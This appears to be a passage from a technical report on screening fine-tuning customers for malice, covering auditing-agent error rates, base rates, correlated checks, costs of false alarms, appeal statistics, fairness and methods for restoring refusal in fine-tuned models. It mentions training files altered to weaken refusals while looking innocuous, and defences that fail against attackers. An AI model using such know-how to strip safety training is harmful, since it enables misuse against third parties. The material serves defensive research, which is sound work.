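With a sample this small, the choice of method matters. The textbook formula gives an interval from −1% to 3%, although a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that this formula usually makes results from small tests look more certain than they are. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which here is about 0.2% to 5.4%, so the two better methods give about the same upper limit.

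One flagged audit in 100 is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. At 5.4%, the agent would flag about 537 of the 9,950 benign jobs, and its precision would be about 5%. At 0.03%, it would flag two or three benign jobs, and its precision would be about 90%. The drifted jobs in the earlier example raised the false positive rate to only 2.9%, which is well inside this interval.

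Even this interval is too narrow, because the 100 audits were 20 audits each of the same five benign models. Auditing one model 20 times shows how much the agent's judgement varies, but gives little evidence of how the agent would treat another customer's model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about a model's repeated answers to one question, which an analyst can't count as separate observations because they are not independent. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the dependence between answers about the same passage tripled the margin of error.

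*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard formula for the size of the problem. If ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model, then 20 audits of each of five models are worth about

100 / (1 + 19ρ)

independent audits. With ρ = 0.2, that is 21. Even if none of 21 independent audits had flagged a benign model, the 95% interval would extend up to 16%. If audits of the same model always agreed, there would be only five independent results, and five clean results would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 52%.

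One flag is not enough data to estimate ρ, but the benign models' risk scores differ, which suggests that the choice of model matters. The 56.2% detection rate is also based on limited data, because its 160 audits covered only eight malicious models.

Egler and colleagues also set the threshold on the same audits they used to calculate both rates, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is. Abbasi and colleagues avoided this by setting thresholds on training data. At one of these thresholds, they caught 80% of the attacks in the training data but only 68.2% of those in the test data.

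A provider could get a much better estimate by auditing many different benign models once each. If it audited 300 and flagged none, it could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate was below 1%. The audits would take much less effort than confirming that the 300 jobs were benign. The sample would also have to include drifted models in realistic numbers.

### The missing base rate

No provider appears to have published what share of its fine-tuning jobs are malicious, so the 0.5% in the example is an assumption.

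The nearest public figures cover all kinds of accounts. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It doesn't give the total number of accounts, so outsiders can't calculate a ban rate. The bans cover breaches of any of its terms, including its rules on supported countries, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them on appeal. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. The almost eightfold rise could reflect more abuse, more users or stricter enforcement, so the trend is also weak evidence of how common malice is.

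A provider can try to work out its own base rate from the share of jobs that a check flags. If q is that share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the base rate is

π = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the first version of the example, the agent flagged 128 of 10,000 jobs, so q is 1.28%. With d = 56.2% and f = 1%, the formula correctly gives 0.5%. But if f were really 1.3%, a provider with no malicious customers would expect about 130 flags. Given how uncertain the 1% value for f is, this method can't yet distinguish a service with 50 malicious jobs from one with none.

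The provider could instead thoroughly investigate a random sample of jobs. If it examined 600 and found no malicious ones, it could be about 95% confident that the base rate was below 0.5%, provided its investigators would have recognised a malicious job. It would need to repeat the investigation when its mix of customers changed, as OpenAI's probably did when OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers.

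### What a second check must add

Suppose the provider wants to be 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1, before it treats a customer as malicious. In the first version of the example, the odds after the agent's flag were 0.28 to 1, so the second piece of evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 9 / 0.28, or about 32.

A check would reach that ratio if it flagged 64% of malicious customers and 2% of honest ones. Of the 28 malicious and 100 benign jobs that the agent had flagged, the check would keep 18 malicious jobs and two benign ones. Precision would be 90%, but the provider would have caught only 18 of the original 50 malicious jobs.

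With the drifted jobs included, the odds after the first flag are only about 0.1 to 1, and the second check needs a likelihood ratio of about 92.

*CANARY*'s reported results are good enough for the first of these cases. It detected all the contaminated models in its main test at a stated false positive rate below 2.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of at least 40. But the 2.5% is partly an assumption. The test also included no benign models that had lost safety, so we don't know the likelihood ratio between malicious and drifted models, which is the one the provider needs most.

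### Why two tests of refusal are not independent

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the checks are independent within each group of jobs. Among benign jobs, for example, a flag from the first check must not make a flag from the second any more likely. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this a strong assumption and notes that it is hard to avoid when researchers have studied each test only on its own. No published study has run both an audit and a review of account evidence on the same fine-tuning customers, so the same difficulty applies here.

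Two refusal tests clearly break the assumption, because a drifted model that fails the first is likely to fail the second for the same reason. Suppose the provider runs a second refusal test after the auditing agent, and each flags 56.2% of malicious jobs, 20% of drifted ones and 1% of the rest. The table shows how many jobs both tests would flag under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the two tests | Malicious jobs flagged twice | Benign jobs flagged twice | Precision |
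|---|---|---|---|
| Independent across all benign jobs | 16 | 8 | 65% |
| Independent among drifted jobs, and among undrifted ones | 16 | 41 | 28% |
| Every malicious or drifted model that fails once fails again | 28 | 200 | 12% |

A provider that multiplied the two likelihood ratios would get the 65%. That is too high even if the tests have nothing in common except that both react to drift, because 199 of the 289 benign jobs that reach the second test have drifted. The true figure would probably be between 12% and 28%, since the models that fail the first test are likely to be the ones that drifted furthest.

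Running more audits with similar language models has the same limitation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Choosing the best available models as auditors may therefore make their mistakes more alike.

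According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, it is reasonable to treat two diagnostic tests as independent only if they rely on different biology. For a provider, the equivalent of a test that relies on different biology might be evidence about the customer's account or later requests, which depends more on the customer's behaviour than on the state of the model.

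Suppose that 40% of malicious customers repeatedly ask for harmful material unrelated to their stated task, and that 1% of honest customers do, whether or not their models have drifted. The likelihood ratio of this sign is then 40, even against drifted jobs, and it would raise precision from 9% to 80%. That makes it stronger evidence than the second refusal test, although it misses most malicious customers.

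The hypothetical 1% could easily be too low for customers with drifted models, who may send harmful requests to test how much safety the models have lost. If 5% did so, precision would fall from 80% to 51%. A provider should therefore measure how its checks overlap by running them all on the same set of jobs with known purposes.

Without such data, it can follow the cautious rule that *Honey authenticity* suggests for forensic reports on suspect honey. If two findings may be strongly correlated, the analyst counts only one of them.

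### Setting the threshold by cost

A 90% standard is reasonable for some decisions and far too strict for others. If p is the probability that a job is malicious, acting on a flag is worthwhile when

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

Suppose a flag leads only to a closer look, and missing a malicious job is 50 times as bad as looking closely at an honest one. The provider should then look whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%, so even the 9% precision is good enough. The 90% standard is right when acting against an honest customer is nine times as bad as letting a malicious one through.

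The provider can use the same reasoning to choose the agent's threshold, which Egler and colleagues leave to each provider. With the fullest set of tools, their agent had a detection rate of 6.2% at a false positive rate of 0%, 56.2% at 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 jobs, without the invented figures for drift. It counts each false flag as one unit of harm and assumes that a flag always stops a malicious job.

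| Cost of a miss, in false flags | No benign jobs flagged | 1% flagged | 5% flagged | Every job flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **94** | 143 | 537 | 9,950 |
| 50 | 2,345 | **1,195** | 1,495 | 9,950 |
| 1,000 | 46,900 | 22,000 | 20,448 | **9,950** |

The right threshold therefore depends on how capable the starting model is. The first row might suit a small open-weight model that a rejected customer can download anyway. The last row might suit a model that can find and exploit new software flaws, because missing one malicious customer could do great damage. For that model, the best policy is to look closely at every job.

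Lowering the threshold from 1% to 5% adds only 3.9 points of detection for four points of false positives. The extra flags have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they are no better than picking jobs at random. The 5% threshold is therefore not necessarily the better choice, even for the provider of a very capable model. It is the best of the four only when a miss is between about 200 and 470 times as bad as a false flag. These rates come from so few audits that the exact limits mean little, but a provider should check that a lower threshold adds information before adopting it.

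Researchers usually set thresholds differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) assumes that a monitor's operator has a fixed budget for false positives, and looks for the monitor that detects the most within it. Its limit is 10%, which would mean 995 false flags in the example. A budget is practical because a provider has a limited number of reviewers. Unlike a threshold set by cost, though, a fixed budget doesn't change when the provider starts offering a more dangerous model. If the cost calculation requires more reviews than the staff can do, the provider has a reason to hire reviewers or restrict who can train that model.

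Thresholds also go out of date. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that appeared in one detector's training data, its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7% at the same threshold. A fine-tuning provider could have a milder version of this problem when customers bring tasks or languages that were missing from the jobs it used to set the threshold. The provider should remeasure the false positive rate whenever its customers, its starting model or the auditing agent changes.

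## Counting what false alarms cost ordinary customers

The threshold calculation counted every false flag as one unit of harm, but a false flag can delay one customer by an afternoon and make another miss a product launch. No provider appears to have published how often its fine-tuning checks stop honest customers. The public evidence is mostly complaints on OpenAI's and Microsoft's support forums. These complaints show what can go wrong, but they don't show how often it does, because they are individual cases and outsiders can't inspect the data behind them.

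### Rejected files and blocked models

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum last active on 17 October 2025, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The customer said that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples, even on a very strict setting, and that GPT-3.5 had trained on the same file. The customer posted the numbers of two failed jobs and asked for an explanation, but the only reply came from another customer, who complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after someone had spent time and money on it.

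OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* mentions that the company screens ChatGPT with an internal version of its public moderation tool, and it may screen training files with a similar one. Customers who clean their data with the public tool can therefore waste their effort. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the public tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest. Another customer had trained a model on examples that the tool flagged.

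The check may also react to details unrelated to harm. A customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* ran two jobs at the same time on the same data. The only difference was whether the standing instructions were labelled "system" or "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other.

Other complaints concern the safety test after training. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. When the new model failed, the customer reran an older job that had passed, with the same data, settings and random seed, and the resulting model failed too. Fraser and colleagues found that safety can vary by several points between seeds, but this customer used the same seed, so a change at OpenAI is the likelier cause. A reply in the thread, last active on 15 October 2025, said OpenAI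 had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again" and suggested retrying in a day or two.

The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where several customers' jobs had stopped with an error during the safety tests. One customer asked what OpenAI had changed, but the person who posted the reply had no more information. Another still had the problem later with new models. In February 2026, customers in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* described a similar error. Two had already tried several completely different datasets, so if the test itself was broken, they were changing data that had nothing wrong with it.

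Ayala had permission to modify the content filters on models deployed on Microsoft's service, but that permission did not cover training. On 25 February 2025, Ayala reported that the data check had found 70 violent examples in the validation file, which is used to measure the model's progress. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to build a classifier, so deleting them would not have solved the problem. Microsoft did not answer in the thread.

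Cohen (2024) described a similar problem on 14 October 2024 in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. The training data included dialogue from films and television. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's public tool flagged, but Microsoft's check still found violence and did not identify the rows that contained it. That thread has no answer either.

Microsoft's support staff may not know why a check has changed. In March 2025, a customer asked whether the threshold for detecting CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs) had moved, and a support moderator could only suggest that OpenAI had "likely" made it stricter (Lin, 2025, *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*).

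Some customers who complain of a false alarm have broken a rule. In late 2024, a customer called wguo6358 complained in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* that OpenAI was rejecting harmless pictures of industrial settings. An OpenAI employee opened the file and listed 12 images to check. Some of the pictures accidentally included people's faces, which OpenAI did not allow.

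That rule also blocked harmless work. The employee confirmed that cartoon people counted as people, which stopped another customer from training a model to label AI-generated characters. A provider that measured errors against its own rule would count neither rejection as a false positive, although neither customer seems to have wanted to do harm. To measure how its checks affect honest customers, the provider has to count harmless jobs that a broad rule excludes as well as those that a classifier wrongly flags.

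### Fees, delays and deleted data

A wrongly flagged customer may lose more from the delay than from the training fee. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 demanded a refund after OpenAI flagged a $500 job for "harassment". The customer said that the data taught a specialised programming language and contained no harassment. OpenAI's support chatbot explained that the company had never charged for the job because the job had failed. By then, the customer had spent a week trying to train the model again, with the job stuck at file validation.

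Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks. It is less clear whether OpenAI did for reinforcement fine-tuning, which cost $100 an hour. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, the company did not bill for safety checks or for work lost through its own errors. In its example of a successful job, the customer paid $400 for four hours of training and nothing for 20 minutes of safety checks on the data and 30 minutes on the model. But the guide doesn't cover a model that finishes training and then fails the safety test. Completing the training triggered the charge, so a customer whose model failed might have had to pay.

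Customers can also lose money if they stop a training run to investigate a warning. When a customer cancels a job, Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, charges for the steps already completed, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs* (2025).

Microsoft charges for requests to a deployed model that its filter rejects if the service has already done some processing. These charges would be very small for the insurer if the filter wrongly stopped 25 of its 50,000 requests. The hourly hosting fee could matter more in a long investigation, because Microsoft charges it even when nobody uses the deployed model.

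A late rejection wastes more of the customer's time than an early one. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers without a problem. The customer then used direct preference optimisation, pairing the same answers with 1,000 worse ones to show the model what to avoid. OpenAI's file check passed the data, but the company blocked the finished model. A customer with a launch date would have had to find out what went wrong, change the data and pay for another run, and the new model might have been blocked too.

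Firms that retrain often are more likely to run into a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, a firm with 50 unrelated jobs a year has a chance of

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

of at least one. Most firms reuse much of their data, so their false alarms probably cluster. Many firms will have none, while a few will meet the same obstacle every time. thomas11 had already received several flags that the customer considered false, but had ignored them because those jobs cost about $5.

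Customers may delete useful data to get a job accepted. One customer in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15. A researcher in the thread wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, which included some crude language. OpenAI's support team suggested modifying or removing problematic examples, but the researcher needed the full dataset to compare the model with others. OpenAI also rejected a public benchmark of political tweets that the researcher tried instead.

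This kind of cleaning is particularly harmful to a classifier. If Ayala's organisation had deleted its violent examples, its model would have had less chance to learn to recognise violence, and anyone who relied on it to do so would have been worse off.

OpenAI had not told customers in the thread which examples had failed, so they also resorted to trial and error, which can look suspicious. OpenAI's employee told wguo6358 that the company had at first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. The vague messages may have slowed some malicious customers, but they also made honest customers' behaviour harder to interpret.

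### Privacy and accusation

To clear up a false alarm, a customer may have to let the provider's staff read its data. OpenAI's employee could explain the rejected images only after opening wguo6358's file, and asked whether to discuss them privately or on the public forum. The customer agreed to a public reply, which was reasonable for factory pictures. A clinic could not do the same with patients' notes, and the insurer might need legal advice before showing anyone its claim reports. A firm that can't share its data may have to abandon a legitimate job or accept an accusation it could have disproved.

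A false accusation can harm a customer even when the provider makes it automatically and in private. OpenAI's rejection message refers to "attempts" to produce forbidden outputs, and an employee may find that hard to explain to a manager or client, particularly if OpenAI won't identify the examples that triggered the rejection.

A ban can do much more damage if the customer uses the same account for other services. In November 2026, a developer reported losing a Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Sharma (2026) reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and blamed its systems for detecting hijacked accounts, not the developer's use of AI. Other developers were already asking whether it was safe to use Gemini on their main accounts. Google replied that misusing Gemini or Antigravity leads to a warning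 and then the loss of that service alone. A fine-tuning provider that also runs a customer's email and storage could limit the harm of a mistaken ban in the same way.

### Which customers face more false alarms

The customers in the forum threads include political researchers, moderation teams, people working with film dialogue and someone drafting election campaign emails. The threads can't establish that these groups have the highest false positive rates, because only customers who speak English, know about the forum and are annoyed enough will post. But the threads are consistent with research showing that classifiers often react to a subject or a style of speech as well as to harm.

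The best-known measurements concern dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this bias from the people who labelled the training data. When labellers knew that a tweet was in that dialect, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Newer classifiers may behave differently, but a provider could easily test its own check for the same bias on customer-service chats in several dialects.

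Current classifiers still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which a model had to match the reference labels for several policies at once, so one wrong label made the whole answer wrong. OpenAI's internal classifier succeeded 52.2% of the time, and the two models the company released for this work scored 46.3% and 43.6%. These figures don't separate harmless content that a model flagged from harmful content that it missed, so they can't be used as false positive rates.

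Medical, security and legal customers are probably at particular risk of false alarms from any check that reacts to the subject of their work, as biologists were when Claude Fable 5 launched. An auditing agent may also give higher risk scores to models from customers who work in a low-resource language, one with little training text, as happened with the Kashmiri model.

Identity checks can also affect some nationalities more than others. In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand and that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause. The complaints came from ordinary Claude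 users, but a fine-tuning provider with similar checks could exclude an honest firm because of its owner's passport.

Small firms probably have more trouble getting a mistake corrected. thomas11 had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI in a year and still dealt with a chatbot. An OpenAI employee in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation* said the company made exceptions after reviewing how partners "big and small" would use the service, not because a customer paid more. That is fairer than selling exemptions, but a small firm still has to learn that the review exists and get someone to carry it out. One customer in the thread about political data had emailed two OpenAI teams and still had no reply a month later.

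### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's half-yearly figures on bans, which cover all kinds of accounts, also include appeals and reversals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
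| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Some appeals may also have been about bans from before 2026.

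These percentages are closer to evidence about precision, the share of bans that were correct, than to a false positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of honest accounts. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 0.37% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the figure would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 10.6% too high, but some will have given up or never seen the notice. The range is too wide to give a useful estimate of how accurate the bans were.

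Counts of successful appeals also leave out mistakes that a company corrects on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in a status update that it had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts and was restoring them. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records the incident as lasting 2 hours and 42 minutes on 5 June.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) claimed that they lost their account in a mass suspension and missed the general restoration because OpenAI had already rejected their appeal. OpenAI's representative replied that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it by hand. The representative dated the mass suspension to 5 July, so this dispute may not concern the June incident. OpenAI's support staff could not reopen the decision to ban Madbaron.

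OpenAI's European transparency report is little help to fine-tuning customers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists services including ChatGPT and the developer forum where customers complain about rejected files, but not the fine-tuning service. OpenAI also classifies some warnings as suspensions of service, so a count of suspensions would include people who never lost access.

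For comparison, the European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU appealed to them. Most moderation concerns posts, and removing a post is less serious than banning an account, so a provider shouldn't treat 30% as a target. The figure does show that a large share of contested decisions can be reversed on review.

### Two tests of fairness

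A provider might reasonably want its check to have the same false positive rate for every group of customers, so that an honest security firm is no more likely to be flagged than an honest retailer. It might also want precision to be the same for every group, so that a flag is equally strong evidence of malice whoever receives it. A check usually can't provide both when malicious jobs are more common in one group than in another.

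Take an invented check that flags 80% of malicious jobs and 5% of honest ones in both groups.

| | General business | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Honest jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious jobs | 10 | 50 |
| Honest jobs flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Malicious jobs flagged | 8 | 40 |
| Precision | 8 of 58, or 14% | 40 of 90, or 44% |

The false positive rates are equal, but a flag on a security job is about three times as likely to be correct. This conflict follows from Bayes' rule, because the odds of malice before a flag are five times higher in the security group. If detection rates are equal, the provider can equalise precision only by making the security group's false positive rate five times that of general business. It could lower the security group's precision to 14% by flagging 250 of its honest jobs instead of 50, which would be absurd. Or it could lower the false positive rate for general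 business to 1%, if it could do so without missing more malicious jobs.

A check that never flagged an honest job would still pass both tests. So would one that detected 80% of malicious general-business jobs but only 16% of malicious security jobs, because it would then flag eight malicious and 50 honest jobs in each group. But its fairness would depend on missing 42 of the 50 malicious security customers.

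Equal false positive rates are the better goal for a check that delays jobs, because other firms' crimes shouldn't make an honest security firm wait longer. Precision matters more when a provider is about to accuse a customer. The provider should then use the precision for that customer's own group, since a 44% chance that a flagged security firm is malicious is little help in judging a retailer.

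False positive rates are also easier to compare than precision. A provider can measure them by running its check on benign jobs from each group, whereas precision depends on the share of jobs that are malicious, which no provider seems to know. The estimates are less certain for small groups. If a provider tests 60 benign jobs in Kashmiri and flags none, it can be about 95% confident only that the false positive rate is below 5%. That rate could still be nearly five times as high as a 1% rate among English-speaking customers.

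### What missed customers cost other people

Honest customers at least chose to use the service and can complain or take their work elsewhere. The people a malicious customer harms didn't choose it, and some of them, such as a dissident in prison, can't appeal to the provider. Anthropic's September 2026 report on the misuse of Claude describes a network of fake dating apps that defrauded users and surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. These cases did not concern fine-tuned models, but they show who is harmed when a provider misses a malicious customer.

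Providers may also have a financial reason to be lenient, because they can lose money by enforcing their rules as well as by annoying honest customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. The figure isn't a base rate for malicious fine-tuning, since it covers every kind of violation and measures revenue, not customers.

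In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, the auditing agent flagged between three and four honest customers for each malicious one. Delaying four firms for a week seems fair if it stops the marketing agency from emptying several people's bank accounts. It seems much less fair if one of the four is the poisons helpline and its callers wait longer for advice, since they never agreed to the wait either.

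If the agency can download a model that writes the same emails, rejecting its job protects few people, and the honest customers still lose their time and data.

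## Responding to a flagged job

In the example of 10,000 jobs, once incidental drift is included, 72% of the flagged models were unsafe but only 9% of the flagged customers were malicious. A provider that can make an unsafe model safe again can therefore respond well to most flags without deciding what the customer wanted. Harsher responses harm honest customers more, so they need more evidence.

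| Response | Evidence it requires | Cost to an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the failed category | A failed test | Time spent on a fix |
| Repair the model and retest it | A result worse than the baseline for similar jobs | A short delay, and perhaps a more cautious model |
| Deploy behind stricter filters | The same, plus a filter that covers the harm in question | Some harmless requests blocked |
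| Human review | Data that don't fit the stated task, or an objection to repair | Strangers may read confidential data |
| Refuse the job | A model that is still unsafe after repair, or a customer who rejects repair and can't show a legitimate need | No model, though the customer can try again |
| Suspend the account | Good reason to expect another dangerous job | Loss of every service on the account |
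| Report to the authorities | Specific evidence of a crime, or a legal duty | An accusation that is hard to withdraw |

A provider can skip steps. If the starting model can find and exploit new software flaws, a person should probably look at the job before anyone repairs or releases anything. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides cover only the first step and blocking the model, and leave the repair to the customer.

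### Adding safety examples

The simplest repair is to train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Guo and colleagues found that just 50 such pairs restored refusal in both of the small models they tested, even after a job with 5,000 ordinary examples. For Llama models trained with LoRA, scores on three tests of general ability then changed by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. The exception was a fully fine-tuned model whose score on yes/no questions about short passages fell by 10.6 points, so a provider has to retest usefulness as well as safety.

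A provider can also mix safety examples into the customer's file before training. This works less well if the two kinds of example look different, because the model can learn to refuse in one format and comply in the other. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, which expands on *Mimicking User Data*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had another language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. For the insurer, a rewritten example might be a claim report followed by a request to explain how to stage the accident, with a refusal where the summary would normally go.

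Eiras and colleagues tested a mixture with 10% safety examples on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using a public set of questions about everyday physical tasks. They trained on the original set and on three versions altered to weaken the model's refusals while still looking innocuous.

| Safety examples | Harmful compliance, ordinary file | Harmful compliance, altered files | Task accuracy, ordinary file |
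|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 28.3% to 56.0% | 86.9% |
| Standard format | 0% | 0% to 23.9% | 88.5% |
| Customer's format | 0% | 0% | 89.1% |

On Llama-2-7B, harmful compliance usually fell below 5% when matched examples made up 1% of the data. With one kind of altered file, unmatched examples never brought it below 40%, even when they made up half the data. For the insurer's 5,000 reports, 1% is about 50 examples, the same number that Guo and colleagues needed after a job of that size.

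Matching requires the provider to rewrite its safety examples for each customer, and Eiras and colleagues warn that someone could design a file to manipulate the rewriting. Models trained with matched examples also refused harmless but alarming-sounding requests more often than models trained with unmatched ones, though less often than the starting model, which refused 78% of them.

### Restraining harmful updates during training

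Two methods from 2026 change the training procedure so that the model learns less from any harmful examples in the file. Both assume the provider has its own set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, worked with attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Many heads put much of their attention on a single word or symbol, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head h, Liu and colleagues measured how much more attention went to the sink when the model read harmful answers than when it read refusals. They call this difference d_h. As they added harmful data to the training file, more heads had a positive d_h, so their method penalises positive values:

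L = L_task + λ · (1/H) Σ_h max(0, d_h)

Here L_task is the usual error on the customer's examples, H is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, intervene twice. Before any customer uses the starting model, they give it extra safety training that makes its error on harmful answers nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly reduce it. Harmful examples then produce only weak updates. During the customer's job, they also compare how probable the model finds the customer's answer a with how probable it finds a standard refusal:

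r = log [p(a | u) / p(refusal | u)]

Each example in a batch gets a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), where the constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ. An example has little influence if the model is much more likely to refuse than to comply.

The table shows the share of harmful test requests that produced unsafe answers and the model's accuracy on the customer's task, first with ordinary training and then with the defence.

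| Method and training data | Unsafe answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, school maths, nothing harmful | 15.1% → 5.5% | 67.2% → 69.4% |
| Surgery, school maths, 20% harmful | 28.0% → 9.3% | 65.1% → 68.4% |
| Antibody, school maths, nothing harmful | 2.1% → 1.0% | 12.2% → 15.8% |
| Antibody, school maths, 20% harmful | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Antibody, general instructions, 20% harmful | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |

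The rows for Surgery and Antibody aren't comparable, because Surgery used Llama-3-8B and Antibody used the older Llama-2-7B. Antibody was much weaker on general instructions than on maths. In both studies, the harmful examples in the customer's file came from the same public collection as the provider's own harmful examples, which probably made the defence easier.

Antibody's weights could be a serious problem for some honest customers. Suppose a batch from the poisons helpline's file has four examples. Three are routine, with r = 2, and one answers a question about a lethal dose that the model is more likely to refuse than answer, with r = −1. If τ = 1, each routine example gets 33% of the weight and the lethal-dose example gets 1.6%. The model would then learn little from the answer that the helpline was paying to teach it. Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on movie reviews, news, maths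 and general instructions, but not on data like the helpline's.

Surgery's results may not carry over to other services. In Seth and colleagues' comparison of repairs for harmless drift, it was one of several methods that barely beat ordinary training, with refusal rates of 22% or less. They ran each method only once and counted refusals, whereas Liu and colleagues counted unsafe answers. Training settings may also matter. In Liu and colleagues' tests, raising the learning rate tenfold increased unsafe answers under Surgery from 8.9% to 23.3% and cut maths accuracy from 68.5% to 6.2%, although ordinary training did about as badly on maths at the higher rate.

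A provider that controls the training can cap the learning rate. Thinking Machines would have more trouble, because its customers write their own training procedure and could leave out the penalty or the weights.

These defences also work better against accidents than attacks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that one form of protection held when a few percent of the data was harmful by accident, but failed against someone who could choose how much of the data was harmful.

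### Repairing a finished model

Some repairs need no access to the customer's data. The quickest that Seth and colleagues tested adds a fixed correction to the weights:

θ_repaired = θ_trained + a (θ_safe − θ_start)

Here θ_safe is a copy of the starting model with extra safety training, and a sets the size of the correction. The provider calculates the difference in brackets once and can then patch each customer's model in seconds. Seth and colleagues compared this patch with two slower methods. One repeats the customer's job with a constraint that protects refusal, and the other trains the finished model against harmful answers. The table shows average refusal rates on harmful requests.

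| Model and customer's data | Starting model | After customer's job | Patched | Job repeated with constraint | Trained against harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

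The patch was enough for mild drift, but the slower methods did better when the model had lost more of its safety. Several repaired models refused more than the starting model, which is good only if they still answer harmless requests. These averages don't show whether they do. Repair can also make a model much less useful. One repair outside the table reduced a model's maths score to zero, while the constrained job raised maths accuracy by 8.9 points over the drifted model.

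Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, designed a patch that should act mainly on harmful requests. They take the average internal state of the starting model on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones, which gives a direction r associated with refusal. They then edit the trained model's weights so that a layer's output h becomes

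h + α (r · Πh) r

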